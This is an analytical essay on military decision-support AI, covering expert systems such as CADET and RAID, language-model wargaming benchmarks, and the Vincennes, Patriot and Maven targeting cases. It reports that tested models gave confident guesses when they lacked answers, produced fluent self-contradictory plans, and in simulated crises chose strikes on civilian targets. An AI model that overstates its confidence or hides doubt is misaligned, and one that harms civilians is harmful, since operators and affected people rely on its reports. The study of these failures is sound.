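| All twenty | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Only those in their original style | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Grades for similar work varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. The developers concluded that CADET was as good as the staffs, but the experiment was too small to establish that. With 36 gradings in all, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.3 points either way, so CADET could have been noticeably worse or better than the staffs.

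The gain in speed is much clearer. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) gives typical figures of 20 minutes for a CADET plan and 16 person-hours for a human one. That is a 48-fold reduction in labour, although the comparison excludes the time needed to enter the data.

The judges assessed the plans on paper, without testing them in a simulated battle. A plan can be complete, feasible and well timed but rest on a wrong idea of where the enemy will attack. In a separate trial at Fort Leavenworth, a team of eight officers with CADET and other aids worked much faster than a team of eight without them and produced plans of similar quality. The developers thought this eased the worry that software would make plans mechanical and predictable, but a trial with only one team on each side is weak evidence for that.

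Kott and colleagues also report that users had trouble understanding CADET's large timetables, even in the Army's familiar format. They suspect that such a table works mainly as shorthand for reasoning its author has already done. If so, officers will find a machine's plan harder to check than their own, and commanders will be less likely to catch the program's errors, as the defenders of battle-management AI had relied on them to do.

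### RAID and the mind of the enemy

DARPA's next project, RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), ran from 2004 to 2008 and tried to predict what an enemy would do, a problem CADET had left to its users. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) calls RAID's subject "intentionally narrow": infantry, with armoured vehicles and air support, fighting guerrillas in a city.

One part of RAID searched through possible moves and countermoves, much as a chess program does. Another used a Bayesian network to estimate the goals and emotions of enemy teams, and a third looked for deception. RAID did not depend on a large rule base built from interviews.

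*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. In each simulated battle, 18 friendly teams of four soldiers and five armoured vehicles faced 20 enemy teams of three. Experienced wargamers controlled the enemy and could use any tactics.

The experimenters ran the battles in pairs that shared the same commander, mission and starting positions. Four experienced staff members helped the commander in one battle, and RAID helped him in the other. The battles were several days apart, and the order varied. The enemy players did not know which kind of opponent they faced and afterwards said they could not tell. This was a much better test than grading plans on paper, because the enemy could react.

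Commanders with RAID scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs. If RAID made no difference, they would do at least that well about 24 percent of the time, so the result could easily be luck. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 points and the staff 72.3, a difference with a statistical significance of 81 percent, below the 95 percent researchers usually require.

The results suggest that RAID could match a four-person staff at this task. It was clearly better at forecasting movement; the staff's distance errors were about twice as large. It also detected demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one case it identified a "cowardly" team on a commander's flank, and he left the flank unguarded and pressed on without that team ever attacking.

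But these experiments left out the main problem the critics had raised, unreliable battlefield data. Both sides had complete and accurate information about every unit's position, strength and movements, "much like a chess game". *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015), by contrast, describes the real commander in such a battle as facing "a bewildering array of information". RAID could not read spoken or written reports or raw sensor data, and a translator program gave it clean data from the simulation.

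The enemy players attempted nine feints. Even with perfect knowledge of where everyone was, RAID identified only four and the human staff three. The critics were right that deception is hard for software, but in this small sample it was at least as hard for experienced soldiers.

DARPA planned to make the next phase far more realistic, with only about 25 percent of the initial intelligence and limited updates during the battle. The 2005 scores are not a sound basis for predicting how RAID would perform under those conditions. A program that searches many moves ahead may lose much of its advantage when it does not know where the units are, although a human staff would also perform worse.

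### Which failures the critics had predicted

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection". DARPA had expected advances in chips, computer designs and AI to combine into intelligent machines. Many parts worked, and speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded their 1983 goals. But DARPA could not join the parts into the system it had promised. Its managers tried at least eight schemes for running the programme, and none lasted long.

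This explanation differs from that of the critics, who had concentrated on the nature of battle and hardly mentioned management. The two overlap, however, on reasoning with uncertainty. DARPA had paid two companies to develop a general-purpose expert system that developers could adapt to any application, but they could not combine this ability with the others required in one product. The critics were right in their central claim about the technology of the time. Edward Feigenbaum, who had done more than anyone to promote expert systems, later conceded that the first generation had turned out "narrow, brittle, and isolated".

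Some DARPA officials came to agree. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over its computing office in 1987, thought that AI needed new ideas more than new money. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which does not get easier with more rowers. He cut the budget for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990.

Later writers disagree about how harshly to judge the whole programme. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, argues that it promised too much and delivered too little, and that its useful by-products do not make it a success. John Alic, in his review of Roland and Shiman's book (*Computer technology*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because research with so many aims has no single measure of success. Alic's point is fair for the research, but Salisbury is closer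 to the truth about battle management, since DARPA had described a specific system for a carrier and did not produce it.

The Pilot's Associate comes closest to the failure the critics had predicted, because it could not reliably interpret what other aircraft were doing. The successes also support the critics, since FRESH and DART worked with facts about friendly forces, and CADET relied on a person for its first estimate of the enemy. RAID was the main exception among the successes, but its designers gave it perfect information.

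Other failures had ordinary causes. The crew of the *Carl Vinson* rejected the ship's first system largely because of how the Navy had introduced it. Late funding may have stopped some of the Pearl Harbor programs, and new orders pushed the Pilot's Associate towards becoming a product before its research was finished. Critics overstate their case when they cite these failures as proof that software cannot handle the confusion of war.

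The critics' worst fear was that commanders would come to rely on a program that gave wrong answers with high confidence. These projects hardly tested that fear, because the ambitious systems never got far enough for anyone to have to rely on them in combat, and DART, which was used in wartime, planned transport that the enemy did not attack.

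## Language models tested with missing and contradictory intelligence

RAID had predicted enemy moves with perfect information about every unit. In early 2026, researchers ran a harder test by asking language models to plan battles from briefings in which much of the information was missing or false. Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and draft plans in ordinary language. They have no rule base, so the critics' objections to expert systems do not automatically apply to them.

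### What a language model does instead of matching rules

A language model converts the user's text into numbers and passes them through a network with billions of adjustable weights to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the network without writing rules about subjects such as aircraft. They adjust its weights until it predicts text well, then train it further to give useful answers.

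In the case of the airliner struck by lightning, the carrier's three rules could not take account of a storm, but an officer can tell a language model that a thunderstorm lies across the air route. The model's training text includes a great deal about airliners flying around storms and lightning damaging electronics, so it can connect these facts even though nobody foresaw the case. Current models also easily handle the cholera case that MYCIN got wrong, and recommend replacing fluids first.

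The critics' first premise, that such programs succeed only in narrow, well-understood domains, was true of expert systems but is false of language models. But a language model's broad knowledge does not replace evidence. If the model receives only a radar track and an unanswered IFF query, it can list a dozen innocent explanations for the silence but cannot determine which is true.

An inference engine stops when no rule matches, whereas a language model can always calculate another word, so it always produces some answer. It can answer "I don't know" only if training has made that reply likely.

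A language model's explanations are also less dependable than an expert system's. MYCIN's traces listed the rules it had used, whereas a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, and the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, count interpretability as a main strength of rule-based planning aids and a continuing weakness of newer methods. Their proposed system combines the two approaches but exists only as a design.

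### The case for using them in data fusion

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo argues that agents built on language models suit data fusion better than earlier software. These agents can plan steps, use other software and remember earlier results. Older fusion systems need every sensor to use the same coordinates and labels, and programmers have to decide in advance what the system should look for. Davidovic suspects that when sensors disagree, these older systems just display the reading with the highest confidence.

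Suppose a radar measures a truck's speed as 45 mph and a camera measures it as 38. Conventional software needs a rule tuned to that pair of sensors, or it may report two trucks. A language model given the context could infer that both sensors are tracking the same truck from different angles and with different delays.

In another of Davidovic's examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number of trucks. Averaging the numbers would hide the discrepancy, which may itself be important. MYCIN's formula hid disagreement in the same way when it reduced two strong, opposed reports to a single 0.5. An agent could instead note the disagreement and send another sensor to look.

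This is a plausible account of what the technology allows, but it is an argument and not a test. Davidovic also concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. The agents decide what to look for and how to interpret it, so the officer who approves a strike has little independent basis for judgement. Defenders of battle-management AI expected the commander to supply the common sense, but a commander who sees only the agent's summary may have nothing to apply it to.

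### How WARBENCH worked

The fullest test of how language models handle flawed intelligence is *WARBENCH*, a benchmark published in March 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built its 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. Of these scenarios, 105 cover civil wars and insurgencies. They removed the names of countries, places and people, and reduced large wars to single local engagements. Each scenario took three to five hours to check and annotate.

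In each prompt, the model commands one side and must produce a plan. One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for the capital of Chad. Government troops hold the presidential palace, and rebels in a six-storey building have cut the road to the airport. If the building collapses, it will fall on a hospital sheltering more than 800 people. The defenders have four tanks with 18 shells between them, and a dust storm has reduced visibility from the air to less than 1.5 km.

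A plan could earn up to ten points: three for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Three language models scored each plan against a checklist, and the researchers averaged the scores and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested nine models in January and February 2026: three leading commercial models, three large open models, and three small enough to run on a laptop. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.84, while the small models scored around 0.2. Claude scored 0.94 in open country but 0.80 in cities. It scored 0.95 when the two sides were fairly evenly matched and 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong as the other.

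Li and colleagues call this "extreme structural brittleness". The phrase is too strong for the best models, because a fall from 0.94 to 0.80 is a moderate decline and fighting in cities is harder for people too.

The paper's example from DeepSeek-V3.2 is more worrying. Asked to reopen the road in the Chad scenario, the model proposed a fake radio message warning the rebels that government helicopters were taking off. But the dust storm had grounded the helicopters, as the plan itself stated, and the rebels would know that too. The plan called for protecting the hospital, but also for snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles, some of which were probably next to the hospital. It also assigned 250 ordinary infantrymen to 125 sniper teams.

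DeepSeek had complete information, but its plan mentioned the dust storm and did not account for it. An expert system would have ignored the storm because none of its rules mentioned it. DeepSeek's plan is fluent and confident, so a tired officer could easily miss the contradiction.

### Removing sentences and planting false reports

To simulate missing intelligence, the researchers removed 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the sentences from each briefing. In a separate test, they replaced the same shares of the tactical data with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Every model received the same altered briefings.

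Claude's score barely changed with 20 percent of the sentences missing and was 0.74 with 40 percent missing, but it fell to 0.52 at 60 percent. Contradictions lowered the score much more, to 0.48 when they affected 40 percent of the data. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the small models, fell from 0.17 to 0.06 under the same conditions.

Li and colleagues also read the plans and found that once more than 40 percent of a briefing was missing, models often planned around whatever simple figures were left. For example, if a briefing gave troop numbers but not the terrain or the position of civilians, the models compared the troop numbers and ignored the missing factors. They did not reliably become more cautious or ask for more information. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other.

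The researchers interpret the drop between 40 and 60 percent as a threshold beyond which a model can no longer form a coherent plan. Repetition in the briefings could produce much the same curve. Suppose, as an illustration, that every important fact appears in two sentences and that the score is proportional to the share of facts the model gets right. Removing 40 percent of the sentences at random would remove both copies of about 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the facts, lowering the expected score from 0.84 with nothing removed to 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.71. Removing 60 percent would lose about 36 percent of the facts and lower the expected score to 0.84 × 0.64 ≈ 0.54.

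The same illustration works for contradictions. If 40% of the sentences are false, both copies are true for 36% of the facts, only one is true for 48%, and both are false for 16%. A planner who tosses a coin whenever two copies disagree will be right about the 36% and half of the 48%, or 60% of the facts, for a score of 0.84 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50.

| Briefing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
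| Complete | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The illustration includes no threshold or collapse of reasoning, yet it comes close to every score. With so few figures, other simple explanations would probably fit equally well. But Claude may have handled missing sentences about as well as the remaining text allowed, and contradictions about as well as a coin toss would.

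Doing no better than a coin toss is a poor result only if the briefing contains clues about which report is right. If one report places the enemy's tanks north of a town, an equally credible report places them south, and there is no other evidence, no analyst can say which is right. A good commander would keep a reserve that could go either way, or send a scout. The models usually did neither, which counts against Davidovic's argument that they can make use of a disagreement. However, the models worked from a fixed briefing. An agent that can send another sensor to look might do better, but WARBENCH did not test one.

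### Reasons to doubt the scores

The checklist gives no points for admitting doubt or asking a question, and the prompt calls for a detailed plan. A commander who replied "find out where the tanks are before moving" could lose points for not specifying targets, forces and timing. The test therefore discouraged caution, even though its authors criticise the models for lacking it.

Full marks for targets also require the planner to identify all of the important ones. If the judges marked plans against the complete briefing, no planner, human or machine, could have earned full marks without the sentences describing the targets. Some of the decline would then reflect the missing information rather than the model's handling of it.

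*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) avoids part of this difficulty. Drinkall argues that decisions in a conflict rarely have a single right answer, so the study counts clearly unacceptable acts. In 90 simulated crises, all three of the older models tested chose some strikes on civilian targets. This method needs no ideal plan for comparison, but it cannot show whether a lawful plan would have worked.

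Three of the nine models tested, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also judged the plans, so each helped mark its own. This could distort the ranking, but it matters less for measuring the effect of bad information, because the same judges marked the plans from complete and altered briefings.

Li and colleagues checked AI judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. The judges matched the experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them. But this check covered whether a plan broke the laws of war, not the tactical scores, and the experts who wrote the checklists specialised in military law.

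The researchers also used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to help write the answers. When historical sources disagreed, they used it to resolve the conflict before people reviewed the scenario. In some cases, the "true" version of events may therefore be the one the model chose.

Some models may also have recognised the battles. The researchers discarded scenarios that models could recite, but their more sensitive test for memorised text works only on open models. A commercial model that recognised a famous siege could have filled the gaps from memory, which would make it look better at coping with missing information than it is.

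The missing sentences were removed at random, whereas an enemy hides the facts that matter most, such as the position of a reserve. Claude's loss of only 0.02 with 20 percent of the sentences missing therefore cannot be used to predict its performance if an opponent chose that 20 percent.

WARBENCH's most important omission is a human comparison. The scores show that contradictory intelligence makes planning worse, but not that models handle it worse than officers do, so they cannot settle whether the critics' third premise, about unreliable reports, counts against language models. People can also do badly, as staff did in the RAID experiments when they missed most of the feints.

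Other studies have compared people with language models, but on different questions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 214 national security experts and several older models through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices but differed significantly on particular actions. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame that deliberately gave every player, including an AI, incomplete information. That design is close to what a comparison would need, but the exercise assessed whether the AI behaved like Russia, not whether it decided better than people.

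Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, describes plans for a more direct contest, in which US Marines and others would fight an AI opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. War on the Rocks points out that human wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, so a handful of games may not settle much.

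The WARBENCH scores also no longer reflect what the best models can do, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger ones since February 2026. Extended reasoning before answering raised Claude's score with complete information by only 0.01, but the published results do not show how much it would help with contradictory reports, where there is more to reason about.

### Tactics against an opponent who adapts

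The German project GhostPlay@Sea tested tactics in simulated battles at sea, and on 5 November 2026 its partners presented results from more than 5,000 runs. *First test* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the simulations pitted uncrewed boats, reconnaissance drones, attack drones and crewed vessels against an AI opponent that could change its behaviour. The project's software agents learned to attack armed speedboats first and to stop using weapons that did not work. They also learned that waiting to be attacked often failed.

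Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), apparently about the same study, reports that tactics written by language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. This is not surprising, because the specialised agents could learn from many repetitions of the same kind of battle, while the language models relied mainly on general knowledge from text.

It is uncertain how far the result extends. hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) reports that one of the presenters was the AI company 21strategies, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Specialised agents also learn the simulator's mistakes. The Naval Review criticised an earlier GhostPlay study because its frigate seemed to lack both long-range anti-ship missiles and close-defence missiles. Tactics that sink such a ship might get the attackers destroyed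 if they used them against a real frigate.

Monroy adds that command systems built on such simulations need the most accurate and current enemy data possible. The 1980s critics doubted that a fleet would ever have such data. Systems that learn by practice do not require interviews with experts, but they still need this data.

The computer game StarCraft is a rough test of newer models. Players see only the areas near their own units and have to guess the rest while the opponent keeps moving. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran 171 matches between language models playing the game directly, and no model got beyond a beginner's level. Older models often played as if the game were turn-based and lost units while working out a move.

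In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave models an hour to write a program that would play StarCraft for them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7 percent of its games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The critics' second premise was that a battle is not a narrow, well-understood domain. These results support a version of that premise, which is that broad knowledge lets a model discuss almost any battle but does not make it good at fighting a particular one. The support is limited because an hour is very little time and StarCraft is not war.

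### Software against Air Force crews

In its DASH experiments, which began in 2025, the US Air Force compared crews of battle managers with software from several companies on the same simulated problems. Neither side of the 1980s debate had a comparison of this kind. The experiments tested decision software in general and were not specific to language models.

The Air Force reported that in one experiment the best software produced workable plans 97 percent of the time. The human crews took about 19 minutes on average, and only 48 percent of their plans were workable. This supports the reply that a battle-management system only has to improve on what people do without it. But comparing the best software with the average crew favors the software. After an earlier experiment, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said the software had been much faster and had offered more options,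 but that the options were not necessarily all viable.

The published figures measure how quickly the software produces plans and whether those plans are workable, but not how well it resists false reports. The figures also make it more important to address the critics' fifth premise, that people will not have time to catch errors. If software offers a plan in ten seconds and an officer needs ten minutes to check it, the officer must either give up most of the time saved or trust the software. A crew could use the extra time to check the plan, but only if the enemy does not force a faster decision.

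### Forecasting from incomplete reports

Forecasting contests come closer to intelligence analysis, because entrants must predict events from incomplete and sometimes conflicting news. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won it before.

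A separate comparison suggests that the best AI and human forecasters are now about equal. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI entrants, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

Unlike WARBENCH's checklist, these contests reward forecasters for stating their doubt honestly, so a program that always sounded certain would do badly over a season. Under a simple scoring rule of this kind, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% will have an average penalty of 0.24, while one who says 95% will average about 0.36.

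The results are strong evidence against the claim by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility that AI programs cannot cope with uncertainty. They also suggest that WARBENCH's models might have handled uncertainty better if the test had asked for probabilities. But unlike a fleet under attack, forecasters usually have days to revise an estimate, and few people are trying to deceive them about any particular question.

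### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The critics' fourth premise was that a program outside its knowledge still gives an answer, with no sign that the answer is worthless. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something close to this. Its test asks factual questions, takes those a model fails to answer correctly, and counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. The late-2026 figures come from its reports *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026):

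| Model | Guessed when it did not have the right answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

If a staff asked each model 300 questions that were beyond it, Astra would give about 177 wrong answers and Argon about 12. The difference shows that developers can greatly reduce confident error, although a model that declines too readily will also leave unanswered some questions it could have got right. The fourth premise is therefore false as a universal claim, but it still describes some of the most capable models fairly well.

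A low guessing rate would help most when information is missing. It would help less against deception, because a model misled by a forged report already has an answer. If three signs all falsely indicate that an approaching bomber is an airliner, even a cautious model may confidently call it an airliner, as a human watch officer might.

Reliability from one attempt to the next is a separate problem. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and other Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, which they built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the question, the average for those five fell to 86 percent.

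Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This matters for a military system that analyzes drone video and satellite photographs, because a model may miscount the trucks in a convoy and then reason well from the wrong number.

This is a milder kind of brittleness than MYCIN's. MYCIN would make the same mistake about every cholera patient, so one test case was enough to expose it. A language model may answer a question correctly in a trial and then fail when an officer words it differently. A staff can ask the same question five times and treat disagreement as a warning. This will catch many unstable answers, but not a mistake that the model makes every time or a false report that all five answers rely on.

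## Automated systems in combat, from Aegis to Maven

WARBENCH and the Air Force's DASH experiments tested software on prepared problems. In combat, people also have to decide whether to act on a machine's output, sometimes within minutes. The best-documented case of such a decision dates from 1988, when the Strategic Computing Program was still running.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis was less ambitious than the system DARPA had planned for a carrier. It tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but people had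 to decide what kind of aircraft each one was.

Some critics at first suspected that Aegis had malfunctioned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The official inquiry found otherwise. For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), engineers reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes. The radar first detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, at 900 feet, and recorded a steady climb until two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Members of the crew remembered something different:

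| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude Aegis recorded (feet) | Altitude a crew member remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

Each of these memories comes from a different person. At 22 miles the crew still understood the situation roughly correctly, but by the time the ship fired its missiles, several of them believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

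### How an airliner became an F-14

The misidentification began with IFF. The airliner's transponder sent only one code, of a type that both civil and military aircraft use. But one operator's display briefly showed a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and the operator announced an F-14. Investigators thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies did not move with it and stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could also carry signals unusually far.

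The ship's main computers never linked the military code to the airliner, so the crew had contradictory IFF information on different displays. Most accepted the wrong version because it fitted what they expected. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The airliner also did not answer repeated radio warnings.

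Other evidence was missing or easy to misread. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, which was consistent with an airliner whose weather radar was off or pointing elsewhere, but also with an F-14 flying with its radar off. The lack of signals led the captain, William Rogers, to hold his fire at 20 miles, although he already had permission to shoot. The crew also checked the airline schedule but missed the flight. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, explains in *The Fog of War* that this was partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones, and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

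One officer did stand up and say that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark.

Even without the F-14 report, the airliner would have had a threatening label. Local orders required American ships to classify every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", although the region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would have had to treat an aircraft with that label the same way as an F-14. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, agreed with most of the investigation but ordered the rule corrected.

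### A climb reported as a dive

When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the crew member who relayed aircraft data began reporting that it was losing altitude. By Crowe's account, Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. His main adviser on air defence repeated the report to him without checking the readout on the console in front of them, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

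Investigators could not fully explain the false reports. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit the situation he already believes he is in. Investigators also considered a simpler mistake, in which the crew member read out the distance, which really was falling, and his listeners took it for the altitude.

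Cox favours a third explanation, which partly blames the computers. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS *Sides* was using. The old number went to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet rather than the airliner.

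The US Department of Defense's investigators concluded that no track crossover had occurred, meaning that the data link had not given two aircraft the airliner's new number. That doesn't rule out a person using its old number, 4474, which had since been given to another aircraft. In the investigators' timeline, that second aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but they don't prove what Rogers asked or heard. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the mix-up as only one possible explanation.

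### What the case says about the critics

The investigation rated the performance of Aegis as excellent and added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. These findings undercut the use of the *Vincennes* as an example of a machine mistaking an airliner for a fighter. The critics of DARPA's plan had relied on people to catch a computer's errors, but in this case the computer's altitude data was correct and people acted on a wrong figure.

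Still, the case gives little support for handing the decision to a machine. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, so no program had judged this one to be an airliner. A program built to make that judgment would have needed rules for a late flight from a military airfield, heading towards a gun battle and ignoring warnings. If someone had entered the F-14 code as a fact, the program might well have reached the same conclusion as the crew.

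The displays also made the correct data hard to use. The large screens that Rogers and his officers watched showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude, which someone had to read from a small readout. Crowe recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. That change might have helped Rogers more than any of the functions DARPA had planned, such as ranking an enemy's likely intentions.

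The critics' fifth premise, about speed, fits the case best. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time a gun jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim another gun that books and equipment fell from the desks. With ten more minutes, someone would probably have rechecked the aircraft's altitude.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter, while Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". They agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he was told, and the investigation found no negligence. Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. According to Cox, some other naval officers believed that Rogers's aggressiveness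 had put him in that situation. The *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters while pursuing the boats.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's own software misidentified two friendly aircraft, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three crew members. Fox News reported that one aircraft was American and the other British. According to the Defense Science Board's (2005) summary of its review of Patriot's performance, one had been classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it belonged to the enemy.

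The best-documented of the three is the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's account of its inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

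This closely resembles Rule 1 of the carrier example, in which an aircraft that approaches without answering IFF counts as hostile. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which seemed to the crew to be working. The soldiers on the ground also had no sign that a fault had caused the silence.

American and British investigators emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found no negligence. Caplin (2004), a statement to Parliament by a British defence minister, also cites the transponder, but adds Patriot's "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles and rules of engagement that did not protect friendly aircraft well enough.

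The British account is more complete, because a failed transponder explains why the battery could not recognise the Tornado as friendly but not why the software classified it as a missile. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from around the world. A narrower definition would have matched fewer aircraft but might have missed a real missile. The designers had to choose between those risks before they knew which war the system would be used in.

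Patriot had no assigned air-defence role in the 2003 war, so its crews were not supposed to target aircraft. In 1991, an order not to fire on aircraft had protected friendly pilots from Patriot. A similar restriction failed in 2003 because the software classified friendly aircraft as missiles, which the restriction did not cover.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board identified three broader weaknesses. The first was Mode IV, the military IFF system, which "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. The critics had worried about surprises, but the armed forces knew about this problem before they went to war.

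The second weakness was that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably exchange tracks or tell when they were following the same target. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak link to its own headquarters. FlightGlobal reports that the battery that fired on the Tornado was operating in autonomous mode. Twenty years after DARPA's plan, data fusion was still not good enough for such a battery to check its judgment against data from other systems.

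The third was how the system worked with its operators. Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for a war with heavy missile attacks, which would have come too fast for people to react to. But in 30 days Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake is likely to happen. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, to use an invented rate, it would report about four false missiles over 41,000 flights, alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of its missile warnings would then be about friendly aircraft. Knowing that the software was right about 99.99% of flights would not be enough for a crew to judge how far to trust the next warning.

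The same automation also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or casualties. The board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. The result was far better than at Dhahran in 1991, when the clock error kept a battery from firing. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and recommended more operator control and changes to the software, displays and training.

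### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude to help choose targets in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staffs manage targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the military used the two together to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

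The figures in their article come from different kinds of sources. The figure of 1,000 targets comes from a Washington Post report. The total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days comes from Pentagon data and includes all strikes, regardless of software's role in them. The figure of 5,000 targets in a single day comes from a book about Maven. None of these numbers measures accuracy or shows how many of the targets people had identified before the war, how many suggestions officers rejected, or how long officers spent on each one.

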